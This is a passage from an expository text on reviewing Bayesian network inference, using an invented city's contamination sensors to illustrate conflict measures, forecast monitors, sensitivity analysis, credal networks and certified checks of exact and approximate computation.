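The design effect corrects for the average dependence, but adding each common cause to the network is better. The city could add a node for the state of each cabinet, with an arrow to each of its ten sensors. The treewidth would rise only from 1 to 2, so inference would remain fast. The network could then explain away some alarms. If a log showed a dip in one cabinet's power, its alarms would count for less, while alarms from the other cabinets would keep their weight.

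A reviewer may also want to recompute the posterior without one suspicious group of observations to see how much it depends on them. In the city example, this takes one subtraction. In a more complicated network, it can require running inference again for each group removed. *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen, 1995) describes an algorithm that is slower than the standard one but makes the probabilities for many subsets of the evidence easy to obtain.

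### Observations that contradict one another

Besides comparing the observations with past data, a reviewer can compare them with each other. A sound set of observations from a situation that the network covers should usually fit together. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, turned this idea into a measure:

conf(e1, ..., en) = log [ P(e1) × ... × P(en) / P(e1, ..., en) ]

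The numerator is the probability the observations would have together if they were independent, and the denominator is their joint probability in the network. A positive value means the observations are less likely together than if they were independent, which indicates a possible conflict.

In their example, a house has a burglar alarm and a seismometer. The alarm has gone off but the seismometer shows no vibration, even though burglars and earthquakes both normally cause some. The posterior probabilities of burglary and earthquake do not show that anything is odd. The conflict measure is 4.5 in base-2 logarithms, which means the two observations are about 23 times less probable together than if they were independent.

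A high value can also come from a rare event that the network does cover. Jensen and colleagues added a flood to the network, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The two observations raise this probability to 0.84. A hypothesis can explain away a conflict if the observations multiply its probability by more than the conflict factor. Here they multiply it by 840, and the conflict factor is 23.

The researchers tested the measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve diseases. The network's builder supplied a full set of findings for a healthy thumb muscle, and the conflict came out at 23.3, which would make the findings about ten million times less probable together than if they were unrelated. The total splits into the conflict within each group of findings and the conflict between groups, so the researchers could trace it to a conflict between two groups. The builder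 then realized that he had given an amplitude of 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict was −1.5, and typical findings for a patient with a muscle disease gave large negative values.

Catching this error is impressive, but it is one error in one network. Jensen and colleagues admitted that they did not yet know how to interpret a particular positive value, so a reviewer has no threshold with a known rate of false alarms. The measure has the advantage of not needing examples of faults. Nielsen and Jensen, in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, based a fault-detection method on conflict analysis because they lacked data and knowledge about the possible faults in the plants.

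In the invented city, this morning's 300 readings have a conflict of about −3.2 with natural logarithms (−4.6 to base 2), which indicates no conflict. But double counting would also lower this value. Suppose the city had only 150 sensors, 95 of them alarmed, and a software fault sent every reading twice. The 150 real readings have a conflict of −0.14 and a posterior of 0.13. Duplicating them changes the conflict to −3.2 and the posterior to 0.96. The reviewer cannot find double counting with this measure, because the copies agree perfectly and agreement counts as evidence of contamination in the network.

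The measure works best for a single wrong value among sound ones because, as *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, a lecture from Aalborg University, explains, a flawed observation correlates negatively with the sound ones. In the city's network, such a contradiction can hardly arise, because each sensor is nearly worthless alone and contamination is rare. No pattern of alarms and silences would raise the conflict above 0.01. On a clean morning, 300 silences would almost certainly mean that the data line was dead, yet they would give a conflict of −0.06.

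### Monitors that run as the data arrive

A network in daily use makes a forecast before each new case, and somebody can score these forecasts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe monitors that use a logarithmic penalty, S = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to what then happened. Some penalty is unavoidable even for a perfect network, so they compare the total with its expected value:

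Z = (sum of S − sum of E) / √(sum of V)

where E and V are the mean and variance of the penalty if the network is right. After enough cases, Z should behave like a standard normal variable, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is suspicious.

A node monitor applies this to one quantity. The unconditional version scores the forecast made without any other evidence on the case, and the conditional version scores the forecast made with all of it. If a node's forecasts score badly, a parent-child monitor repeats the test for each combination of the node's parents' states. A global monitor adds up the penalties for all the evidence, and the difference between two networks' totals measures how strongly the data favour one over the other.

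Spiegelhalter and colleagues tried the monitors on CHILD, a network for diagnosing heart and lung disease in newborn babies, using 168 cases referred to a London hospital in 1988 and 1989. An expert supplied its starting probabilities, and the network updated them after each case. The unconditional monitors reached 2.61 for the disease itself and 1.96 for birth asphyxia. Without updating, both were close to 6. Based on the expert's probabilities, about 6 of the 31 babies with birth asphyxia were expected to have one particular condition, but 19 did.

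They also compared CHILD with a naive network in which all the findings are conditionally independent given the disease. After only 11 cases, the data favoured CHILD by more than 100 to 1. But CHILD gave the highest probability to the true disease in 110 of the 168 cases, and the naive network did so in 113. CHILD did give the true disease a higher probability on average, with a geometric mean of 0.40 against 0.36. A false independence assumption may therefore do little harm when only the most likely diagnosis is needed, but more when a decision depends on the size of the probability.

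Wilkerson and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs*, later used the monitors to narrow down a fault in a four-node network of family circumstances and hospital admissions, built from a five-year study in New Zealand. Three nodes passed, but the fourth, the number of stressful events in a family's life, scored 2.95 unconditionally and 2.45 conditionally. The parent-child monitors showed that the misfit came mainly from families with both low social background and low economic status.

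Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, provide free software for these checks and try it on 392 medical records. The forecasts of diabetes became suspect after about the 300th record, and the problem was in the forecasts for women with low blood glucose and a high body mass index. This test was lenient because the program had used the same 392 records to choose the network's arrows. A reviewer should ask for a test on records that the builders never used. In a network with 300 nodes, about 15 monitors would go beyond 1.96 even if the network were perfect.

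In the city, the node monitors wouldn't detect the effect of the shared cabinets. On a clean morning, the network gives every sensor a 0.5 probability of raising an alarm, whatever its neighbours do. Each sensor raises an alarm on half of the mornings, so none looks surprising by itself. The monitors also couldn't detect a wrong false-alarm rate, because a forecast of 0.5 gets the same penalty whether or not the sensor raises an alarm. The reviewer could check that rate better by counting the alarms.

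A global comparison would find the cabinets quickly, but only if somebody already suspected them and built a second network that included them. If that network had the right correlation for the cabinets, its total penalty would be lower by about 4.6 on an average clean morning, which is odds of about 100 to 1 in its favour.

### Searching for the largest discrepancy

*Fast Discovery of Unexpected Patterns in Data, Relative to a Bayesian Network* (Jaroszewicz and Scheffer, 2005) describes a program that searches for disagreements between a network and a database without the user having to suspect particular quantities first. For any set of quantities, the program compares how often each combination of values occurs in the database with the probability that the network gives it, and looks for the sets with the largest absolute difference. Checking every set exactly would take too long, so the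 program samples from both the network and the database and drops sets once they can no longer be among those with the largest differences. The user chooses a tolerance and a confidence level. In the experiments these were 0.01 and 95%, so with 95% confidence the program overlooked no set whose difference was more than 0.01 larger than those it reported.

On a problem with 61 quantities, the search took 1,795 seconds, while an exact method took 8,456. With 70 quantities, the exact method ran out of time and memory. Jaroszewicz and Scheffer then drew a million records from a version of MUNIN with 189 nodes and built imperfect copies of the network from small parts of the data. The largest discrepancy in any pair of quantities was 0.41 for a copy built from 100 records and 0.07 for one built from 1,000. On a network of 1,003 nodes, the search took almost five hours when limited to sets of at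 most two quantities. The faults in these networks came from learning on too little data, so the experiments don't measure how well the search would find a cause that a human builder forgot.

The guarantee also covers only the database, which is a sample of how the world behaves. In the city, two sensors in the same cabinet both alarm with probability 0.275 on a clean morning, whereas the network gives 0.25. This difference of 0.025 exceeds the tolerance. But with only a year of mornings, random variation would produce a discrepancy of about 0.1 in some pair of independent sensors, so the pairs with the largest discrepancies on the list would mostly be there by chance. A reviewer should check those pairs on fresh data before changing the network.

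Errors about rare events are harder to find because the search subtracts probabilities. If contamination happens on one morning in 1,000 and a network puts it at one in 10,000, the network is wrong by a factor of ten, but the difference is only 0.0009. Dividing the probabilities instead would expose the error if the database contained enough contaminated mornings to estimate their frequency. At one in 1,000, the city would need about 27 years of daily records to expect ten contaminated mornings.

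## Checking the probabilities by changing them

Even if the reviewer has traced the 300 readings and found no dependence between them, the posterior is still calculated from the 0.6, the 0.5 and the prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and all three may be guesses. Sensitivity analysis tests how much a wrong guess would matter. The reviewer picks one of the numbers, asks people who know the subject for the lowest and highest values they would accept, and recomputes the posterior across that range to see whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same throughout, the reviewer doesn't need to know the exact value.

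Suppose, for simplicity, that the city closes the supply whenever contamination is more likely than not. The margin, the distance in log-odds between the posterior and the level at which the decision would change, is then 3.19. The prior odds would have to be below about 1 to 24,000 to change the decision. If the experts disagree about whether contamination happens on one morning in 300 or one in 5,000, they don't need to settle it, because the decision is the same either way. The decision is much more sensitive to the 0.5.

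### How the posterior depends on one entry

Trying out values by hand is slow in a network with thousands of table entries. Fortunately, the posterior depends on any single entry in a simple way. For each possible state of affairs, the network multiplies one entry from each node's table, so an entry x appears at most once in each product. If the node has two states, the other entry in the same row is 1 − x, and no product contains both. The probability of the hypothesis together with the observations is a sum of such products. It never contains x squared, so it has the form αx + β. The probability of the observations alone is also a sum of such products, γx + δ. The posterior is the first divided by the second:

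P(hypothesis | observations) = (αx + β) / (γx + δ)

The four constants don't depend on x. If a node has more than two states, analysts usually scale the other entries in the row in proportion, which preserves the formula.

In the three-node network of contamination, valve switch and chlorine drop, let x be the probability of a drop when the water is clean and nobody has switched a valve. The table puts it at 0.01. After a drop, the posterior probability of contamination is

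0.0009045 / (0.94905x + 0.0458595)

and doubling x to 0.02 only lowers it from 0.016 to 0.014. If the maintenance log shows that nobody switched a valve, the formula becomes 0.0009 / (0.999x + 0.0009), and the same doubling cuts the posterior from 0.083 to 0.043. An entry that hardly matters for one set of observations can therefore matter a lot for another, so an analysis that the builders did on some other case may not apply to this morning's.

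The graph of such a function is a straight line or part of a hyperbola, which can be nearly flat on one side and steep on the other. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, use a fictitious medical network in which a patient has a raised calcium level but is not in a coma. The network gives this patient a 0.125 probability of having a brain tumour. It sets the probability that someone with raised calcium and no tumour falls into a coma at 0.80. Lowering that entry to 0.50 reduces the tumour's probability to 0.05, but raising the entry by half as much, to 0.95, increases the tumour's probability to 0.36. The closer the entry gets to 1, the less likely a patient without a tumour is to be conscious, so a conscious patient is more likely to have one.

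### Finding the function for every entry

In *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, a paper from 2000, Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013) show how to find the constants for all entries at once. Their program arranges the nodes in a tree of overlapping clusters, so that each node shares at least one cluster with all its parents. An inward pass combines the observations cluster by cluster until it reaches a central cluster, and an outward pass sends the combined information back out. Afterwards, each cluster holds the joint probability of its own states and all the observations.

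The program can now read off the constants locally. Let x0 be the current value of an entry in a two-state node. The cluster's table divides the probability of the observations into a part S1 that uses x, a part S0 that uses 1 − x, and a remainder R that uses neither. For any other value of x,

P(observations) = S1 × x/x0 + S0 × (1 − x)/(1 − x0) + R

which gives γ and δ. The same arithmetic gives α and β once the program has fixed the hypothesis as true. The paper's abstract counts one inward and one outward pass, but the procedure in the body uses a second outward pass for this last step. Either way, the cost is close to that of computing the posterior once, whereas earlier methods needed three full computations for every entry. The saving doesn't help with a network too densely connected for exact inference, because the passes are themselves exact inference.

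The software from Leonelli and colleagues also calculates these functions. When a posterior looks wrong, the software can find the changes to the entries that would correct it.

### A number that the network uses 300 times

In the city, each sensor has its own table, so the theorem applies to one sensor's false-alarm rate. Raising that rate from 0.50 to 0.54 for a sensor that alarmed lowers the posterior from 0.960 to 0.957. Even a rate of 1, which would make the alarm weak evidence against contamination, lowers it only to 0.92. For a silent sensor, the worst value is 0, which also gives 0.92. A reviewer who tested all 300 false-alarm rates one at a time would conclude that none of them could change the decision.

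A general result seems to support that conclusion. Renooij and van der Gaag (2012), in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds*, discuss a limit on how steeply a posterior p can change with a single entry x, whatever the observations:

slope ≤ p(1 − p) / (x(1 − x))

Only entries close to 0 or 1 can have a steep slope, so Renooij and van der Gaag conclude that small shifts in an entry of 0.5 have little effect. For the city's posterior and a rate of 0.5, the slope is at most 0.15, so shifting the rate by 0.04 moves the posterior by at most about 0.006.

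But the city's builders never estimated 300 separate rates. They wrote one number into 300 tables, and if it is wrong, it is wrong in all of them:

| False-alarm rate of every sensor | Log-odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 6.63 | 0.999 |
| 0.50 | 3.19 | 0.96 |
| 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 0.54 | −2.26 | 0.09 |

The decision changes at about 0.522. The single-entry theorem doesn't cover this change, because x now appears 300 times in each product for clean water. With K = 0.6^190 × 0.4^110, the posterior is

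K / (K + 1,000 × x^190 × (1 − x)^110)

At 0.5, its slope is 40 times the limit for a single entry.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) reports the same pattern in networks that repeat their structure at every time step. If such a network uses an entry at each of n steps, the posterior is a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows with n. The paper's example monitors intensive-care patients for pneumonia caused by ventilators. On the fourth day, one patient has a 0.134 probability of pneumonia, and the doctor orders more tests if the probability is between 0.12 and 0.64. The network assumes that 70% of pneumonia patients have a raised white-cell count, but few experts could say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below 67.6%. If it were below, the patient's probability of pneumonia would drop below 0.12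 and the doctor would neither test nor treat.

Such polynomials can also change direction, which the single-entry function never does. The city's posterior falls to almost zero as the false-alarm rate approaches 0.63, then rises again, reaching 0.92 at a rate of 0.75. It rises because sensors that alarm so readily would be very unlikely to stay silent 110 times in clean water. The reviewer therefore has to test the middle of a shared number's range as well as its two ends, whereas the ends are enough for a single entry.

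The posterior is less sensitive to the alarm rate in contaminated water than to the false-alarm rate. Lowering the alarm rate in contaminated water from 0.6 to 0.56 gives a posterior of 0.64, and raising it to 0.64 gives a posterior of 0.98. The city can measure only the false-alarm rate, because it has no readings from contaminated mornings. A month of clean mornings provides 9,000 readings, which determine the average false-alarm rate with a standard error of about 0.007, even if sensors in the same cabinet have a correlation of 0.1. That is usually enough to distinguish 0.50 from 0.52.

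### A limit that holds for every question

Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, measure how much a change in the tables disturbs the whole network. Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and let w range over every complete state of affairs. Their distance is

D = ln max P(w)/Q(w) − ln min P(w)/Q(w)

The odds of any hypothesis, given any observations, can then change by a factor of at most e^D, so the log-odds change by at most D.

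For one entry of a two-state node, D is the change in the entry's own log-odds. Moving one sensor's rate from 0.50 to 0.54 gives a D of 0.16, while the posterior's log-odds change by 0.08. The reviewer can use D to set aside, without running the network again, any single entry whose plausible values all lie within 3.19 of its current value in log-odds.

If all 300 rates move to 0.54, D is 300 × 0.16, or about 48, but the log odds actually change by about 5.5. A limit of 48 is too loose to help the reviewer, because it allows odds of 24 to 1 in favour of contamination to become more than 10^19 to 1 against it. Chan and Darwiche add distances only for tables that have no nodes in common. The sensors' tables share a parent, but adding their distances still gives the exact D here, because the largest and smallest ratios both occur with clean water.

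The limit is so loose because it has to hold for every question the network could be asked. The odds that all 300 sensors alarm on a clean morning, rather than none, do change by the full factor of e^48. The odds of contamination change by much less, because the effects on this morning's alarms (−14.6) and silences (+9.2) partly cancel. Using the distance alone, the city could guarantee the decision only if it knew that the false-alarm rate was below 0.503, but the decision actually holds up to 0.522.

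### Experiments that found little sensitivity

A shift of only 0.02 in one number uses up almost the whole margin. This seems hard to reconcile with well-known experiments by Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), who concluded in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* that even very imprecise probabilities may do little harm to diagnosis. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) explain the result in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, a conference paper from the same year as the experiments.

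The researchers took three networks, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, from a larger one for liver and bile diseases. They converted each probability to log-odds in base 10, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3, and converted it back. At the lowest level, the noise typically multiplies or divides the odds by 10, so a probability of 0.8 could easily become 0.98 or 0.29. They added noise separately to three types of probability: the chance that a disease produces a finding, the chance that something outside the network produces it, and the prior probability of each disease. They made ten noisy copies for each combination of network, noise level and type of probability, which gave them 273 networks including the three originals. They did 291,200 runs of these networks on simulated patients whose diseases were known.

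For each run they recorded the probability that the network gave to the truth. Without noise and with all the findings available, the average was 0.978. Noise lowered the averages in every network, but the drop was modest for the amount of noise added and became sharp only at the highest level. Noise in the links between diseases and findings had the largest effect. Pradhan and colleagues also found that replacing four grades of severity with "present" or "absent" had no significant effect, and that including patients with diseases missing from the network had a modest one. Henrion and colleagues concluded that choosing the right diseases, findings and arrows matters more than getting precise numbers.

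This doesn't contradict the city example, mainly because the researchers drew the noise independently for each number. Suppose each of the city's 300 false-alarm rates is off by about 0.02 in a random direction. The log-odds then typically move by about 0.7, and the posterior stays between roughly 0.92 and 0.98. If all 300 rates are too low by 0.02, the posterior falls to 0.56. A 0.02 change in a rate is about 0.035 on the researchers' scale, a thirtieth of their smallest noise. Henrion and colleagues say that their results are specific to the type of noise they tested, and they suggest also studying systematic biases in human judgement.

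Independence protects the posterior only against small errors, though. If each of the city's false-alarm rates received independent noise at the researchers' lowest level, the errors would not cancel. When a sensor raises an alarm, a rate that is much too low raises the log-odds of contamination by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers them. When a sensor is silent, a rate that is much too high has the larger effect, and it also raises the log-odds. On average, the noise would add about 140 to the log-odds, which would put the network's probability of contamination at practically 1. A reviewer whose aggregator adds up hundreds of weak observations therefore can't rely on the medical result, even if the errors are independent.

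### Where later work disagrees

Henrion and colleagues object to the average itself because it hides errors that cancel out. Suppose 70% of the patients with certain findings have a disease. System A gives each of them a probability of 0.7, while system B gives a random half of them 1 and the other half 0.4. Both systems score 0.58 on average, but a doctor who treats anyone with a probability above 0.5 would treat all the patients under A and only half of them under B. For this reason, Kjærulff and van der Gaag argue that the variation in the posterior matters more than its average, and they mention a study with real patients that found high sensitivities.

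Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested three networks that diagnose faults in aircraft systems. Some were more sensitive to imprecise probabilities than earlier work had suggested. Kipersztok and Wang recommend looking at the order of the most probable causes, which seems sensible for a mechanic deciding which part to inspect first.

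*Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (Oniśko and Druzdzel, 2024) is the most direct challenge. It repeated the 1996 experiment on Hepar II, a 70-variable network for liver disease, using the records of 699 patients. Noise slightly raised the average probability of the true diagnosis. But it also changed the ranking of diseases for individual patients, so a doctor using the noisy network could have pursued the wrong disease.

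They then counted how often eight medical networks, including Hepar II, put the correct diagnosis first. Noise made all eight less accurate by this measure, although a standard deviation below about 0.2 made little difference. When they biased the noise, making the probabilities too extreme, as overconfident experts do, did the least harm, and making them too moderate did the most. But the test only checks which diagnosis comes first, so an overconfident network would pass even if it gave the correct disease a probability of 0.99 when it should be 0.7. The result therefore doesn't show that overconfidence is safe in general.

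The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. The 1996 result holds for an average over many patients, most of whom had clear-cut diagnoses once all the findings were known. It doesn't guarantee that the posterior is reliable for one patient or one morning.

### Changing several numbers at once

Varying entries one at a time can also miss effects within a single table. Chan and Darwiche describe a fire-alarm network in which the probability that somebody tampered with the alarm is 2.87%, given that people are leaving a smoky building. Changing several entries in the alarm's table together can bring this down to 1%, but changing any single entry can't. A reviewer who tries only single changes might therefore think that the table is irrelevant.

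Analyzing changes to several entries in one table takes little more computation than analyzing a change to a single entry, but each further table multiplies the computation by that table's size. The numerator and denominator of the formula each have up to four constants when two entries change, and up to 2^n when n entries change. Analysts therefore rarely vary more than two entries at once.

Uncertainty analysis takes less computation. It draws a random value for every probability from its plausible range, computes the posterior, and repeats this many times. Van der Gaag and colleagues note that the analyst can stop at any point and still have a usable result. The analysis produces a spread of posteriors but doesn't identify which probability caused it. The choice of random distribution can also bias the results, since normally distributed noise around a probability near zero produces impossible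 negative values.

Suppose the city's false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.01, the 0.6 has a standard error of 0.02, and the prior odds are typically off by a factor of two. If each draw uses one false-alarm rate and one value for the 0.6 across all the sensors, the posterior falls below one half in about 6% of draws. If the program draws separate values for each sensor, this happens in only 0.2% of draws. The reviewer has to know which method the program used, because a list of 601 table entries doesn't show that they all come from only three numbers.

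Global sensitivity analysis also divides the spread among its causes. It usually uses the Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that comes from one input, either alone or including its interactions with other inputs. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) calculates these indices by adding a node to the network for each uncertain number. This would normally make the tables far too large, so the method breaks them into smaller factors. On a range of networks, some built by experts and others learned from data, the indices sometimes differed significantly from the results of changing one number at a time.

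In *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2021) presented an earlier method that measures the influence of observations instead of table entries, and applied it to networks for project risk and engineering reliability. The method gives exact indices whenever exact inference is possible and allows for correlated inputs, so it could help a reviewer decide which of many readings to trace first.

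The shared false-alarm rate accounts for about 66% of the variance in the city's log-odds, the 0.6 for 21% and the prior for 12%, so the reviewer should have somebody measure the false-alarm rate first. But if the program treats the 300 sensors' false-alarm rates as separate numbers, the prior becomes the largest single source of variance, at 44%, and no sensor's rate accounts for even 0.1%. The reviewer would then focus on how often water supplies get contaminated instead of on the false-alarm rate.

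### Ranges in place of numbers

A credal network uses a range for each probability where an ordinary Bayesian network uses a single number, and it produces a lower and an upper posterior. It suits an expert who would say "between 0.49 and 0.51" but has no reason to prefer any value in that range. An analyst can also make one from an existing Bayesian network by adding a margin of error to each probability. *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian networks using credal networks*, a guide to the pyAgrum software library, does this and calls the method fairly efficient.

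If every entry can vary separately, the posterior never reverses direction as one entry increases and the others stay fixed. The lowest and highest posteriors therefore occur with each entry at one end of its range. With n uncertain entries, there are up to 2^n combinations to compare. Better algorithms avoid some of this work, but the problem is NP-hard in general.

The city's network is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each false-alarm rate lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and everything else is exact. The posterior is lowest, at 0.06, when the 190 sensors that alarmed have a rate of 0.51 and the 110 silent ones have a rate of 0.49. The opposite assignment gives the highest posterior, 0.9999. But it is implausible that the sensors' rates would match their readings in either of these ways. If all 300 sensors share one rate in the same range, the posterior lies between 0.84 and 0.99,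 and the city should close the supply whatever the exact rate is. A credal network that lets every table vary freely would leave the city undecided, so its builders have to specify which entries must be equal.

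## Checking the calculation without repeating it

Recomputing the posterior with a false-alarm rate of 0.52 is only useful if the program computes posteriors correctly. A second program can easily redo the sum for the invented city. In a densely connected network, however, a second run can take as long as the first, and it will repeat any bug if it uses the same program. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to check the calculation, and which of these a reviewer can use depends mainly on whether the program is meant to compute the posterior exactly or only approximate it.

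### Exact inference as a polynomial

Karimi and colleagues designed their proof system for a reviewer who gives a hard inference problem to computers that may be faulty or run by dishonest people. The computers return a polynomial that contains the answer, and the reviewer tests the polynomial at a random point.

The three-node network is small enough to show how this works. Suppose the reviewer wants the probability of a chlorine drop, which is the number the program divides by to get the posterior. Let Z be 0 if nobody switched the valve and 1 if somebody did. Every table entry that depends on the valve then becomes a straight line through its two values. The probability of the valve's state becomes 0.95 − 0.90Z. The probability of a drop becomes 0.01 + 0.89Z in clean water and 0.90 + 0.09Z in contaminated water. Multiplying the tables and summing over clean and contaminated water gives

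h(Z) = (0.95 − 0.90Z) × [0.999 × (0.01 + 0.89Z) + 0.001 × (0.90 + 0.09Z)]

h(Z) = 0.0103455 + 0.834939Z − 0.80028Z²

h(0) is the probability of a drop with no valve switch, and h(1) is the probability of a drop with one valve switch. Their sum, 0.05535, is the answer.

The computers return the three coefficients. The reviewer picks a random number, say 7, and calculates h(7) in two ways. The coefficients give −33.3588015. The reviewer then puts Z = 7 into the tables, where the three entries become −5.35, 6.24 and 1.53, and sums over clean and contaminated water. This also gives −33.3588015. These numbers are not probabilities, and 7 is not a real valve state, but the two results must agree if the coefficients are right. If the coefficients are wrong, the results can agree for at most two values of Z, because two different polynomials of degree 2 meet at most twice. A reviewer who picks Z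 at random from a million possible values has at most a two in a million chance of missing the error.

In a network this small, the check saves no work. In a larger one, the method uses a single number, Z, to represent the states of a chosen group of unseen quantities, called the cutset. Each combination of states has its own value of Z, and further polynomials convert Z back into a state for each quantity. Fixing Z removes the group from the network and leaves an easier inference problem. To find all the coefficients of the polynomial, the computers have to solve that problem at more points than the polynomial's degree, while the reviewer solves it at only one.

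Suppose a larger city has 60 unseen valves and pumps, each on or off, and every two of them jointly affect some sensor. The treewidth is then 59, the highest possible for 60 quantities, and exact inference takes about 2^60 operations, or 36 years at a billion per second. With half of the valves and pumps in the cutset, the check takes about 2^31 operations, or two seconds. This is roughly the square root of the number of operations needed for inference. Both times are too low because they leave out smaller factors. The polynomial would have almost 2 trillion coefficients, so the checker would need about half an hour just to read them.

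To avoid rounding errors, the system turns the probabilities into whole numbers and works with remainders after division by a large prime. It repeats this with several primes, and the remainders together determine the full answer. A wrong polynomial of degree d has at most a d/|F| chance of passing the test, where |F| is the number of values that Z can take. With a prime near 2^64, this bound is about one in ten million for the 60 valves and pumps. Testing r random points lowers it to (d/|F|)^r. Karimi and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even if an opponent with unlimited computing power deliberately prepared the wrong polynomial, but the reviewer must keep the random point secret until the polynomial arrives.

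The computers can also correct some of their own errors. Three points determine a polynomial of degree 2. If seven computers each calculate one point, they can recover the polynomial even when two of the points are wrong. In general, e points on a polynomial of degree d are enough to correct up to (e − d − 1)/2 errors.

This convenience for the reviewer requires more computation during the inference itself. Karimi and colleagues describe the overhead as small, but by their formula the inference takes about D × m times as much computation as the standard method they build on, where D is the largest number of states and m is the number of tables. With 60 valves and pumps and a sensor for every pair, that is a factor of 3,660. The work divides well among processors, since they don't need to communicate, but the paper proves a theorem and reports no experiments. For a network that is nearly a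 tree, a reviewer would do better to repeat the inference.

### Certificates for exact counts

Another approach turns the network into a logical formula and certifies a count of its solutions. It treats each row of the three tables as a biased coin. The coins for contamination and a valve switch come up heads with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05, and those for the four rows of the chlorine table with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.99. Chlorine drops if the coin for the row that applies comes up heads. A formula with four clauses can express this condition, and 32 of the 64 possible outcomes of the six coins satisfy it.

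Weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that satisfy a formula. Logicians call each of these outcomes a model of the formula, which is a different sense of the word from a model of the water supply. Here the probabilities add up to 0.05535. The probabilities of just the outcomes with contamination add up to 0.0009045, and dividing that by 0.05535 gives the posterior of 0.016.

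The fastest programs, called knowledge compilers, rewrite the formula as a graph of ANDs and ORs with two restrictions. The parts joined by an AND share no variables, so their weights can be multiplied. The parts joined by an OR can't be true together, so their weights can be added. One pass through the graph then gives the count. But knowledge compilers are complicated, and normally nothing guarantees that the graph is equivalent to the formula.

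*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) provides that guarantee. One program writes a certificate, a list of small logical steps proving that the formula and the graph imply each other. A much simpler program checks each step, and the count is then computed from the checked graph. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the compiler or the program that wrote the certificate, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. The researchers also wrote a version of the checker in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs about programs, and proved it correct.

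The test used 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. A compiler called D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and the system fully checked 111 of those. For seven more, it confirmed only that the count was not too high, and for the other five it confirmed nothing. Writing and checking the certificates for the 111 took between 0.27 and 177 times as long as the compilation, with a median of 12.5. Some of the proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes. For most of the formulas, the certificate therefore saved no work, but it meant the reviewer didn't have to trust the compiler.

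The checkers have had faults too. The 111 checks used a faster C program that nobody had proved correct. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) found that this program gave a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. In the example they print, a 19-digit number is wrong from the 14th digit on. The program mishandled fractions, and they fixed it by changing one line. The Lean checker gave the right count for all 91, but its proof relied on two unproved lemmas until Fichte and Szeider removed the dependence.

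Bryant and colleagues found a flaw in an earlier certification system, which could accept a graph with four solutions as equivalent to a formula with six. Yet in thousands of runs, they never saw D4 produce a wrong result. The known errors in this small field were therefore mostly in the checking. A count that was wrong only from the 14th digit would not change any decision about a water supply, but a reviewer should still ask who verified the checking program.

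The new tool from Fichte and Szeider turned 96 of the same 180 formulas into theorems in Lean. Its checks took about a quarter as long as those of the earlier Lean checker, but the median time for the whole Lean process was still 15.7 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for D4. The tool handles only unweighted counts, which treat every assignment as equally likely, so it can't yet certify the posterior of an ordinary Bayesian network.

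A reviewer who has graphs from two different compilers can use a test that needs less computation. Bryant and colleagues describe giving each variable a random weight and evaluating both graphs. If the results differ, the graphs are certainly not equivalent. Graphs that aren't equivalent give different results more than half the time, so a few repetitions will probably reveal the difference. As with the polynomial, a random input exposes an error without the reviewer knowing where to look. But the test would not find a mistake that both compilers made.

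### Simulated cases with known truths

These certificates are for exact results. If a program only approximates the posterior, the reviewer needs another way to judge how good the approximation is. The usual method is simulation-based calibration (SBC), which tests the program on invented cases whose true answers are known. Suppose the city has a program that estimates how much of a contaminant is in the water. SBC then works as follows:

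1. Draw a true amount from the prior.
2. Simulate a set of observations from it, using the network's probabilities.
3. Run the program on these observations and take, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Record how many of the 99 draws are below the true amount. This is its rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat with many new true amounts, and test whether all 100 ranks are equally common.

If the program is exact, the true amount's rank among the 99 draws is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. This is because, given the simulated observations, the true amount is in effect a hundredth draw from the same exact posterior. Too many ranks near both 0 and 99 mean that the program's posteriors are too narrow. Too many at only one end mean that its estimates are consistently too high or too low. Many sampling methods produce draws that depend on one another, and the analyst has to thin them before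 ranking.

In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the method on a simple model with normal distributions. They deliberately shrank the posterior to a third of its proper width, so that a nominal 95% interval would contain the truth only about 49% of the time. The ranks clearly showed the fault. Widening the intervals by a factor of 3.08, a correction derived from the same simulations, brought coverage to 95.1%. This corrects the average over all simulated cases and may not suit a particular case.

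SBC can also find programming mistakes, as long as somebody writes the simulator separately. If the inference program uses a false-alarm rate of 0.05 where the simulator uses 0.5, the ranks will be far from uniform.

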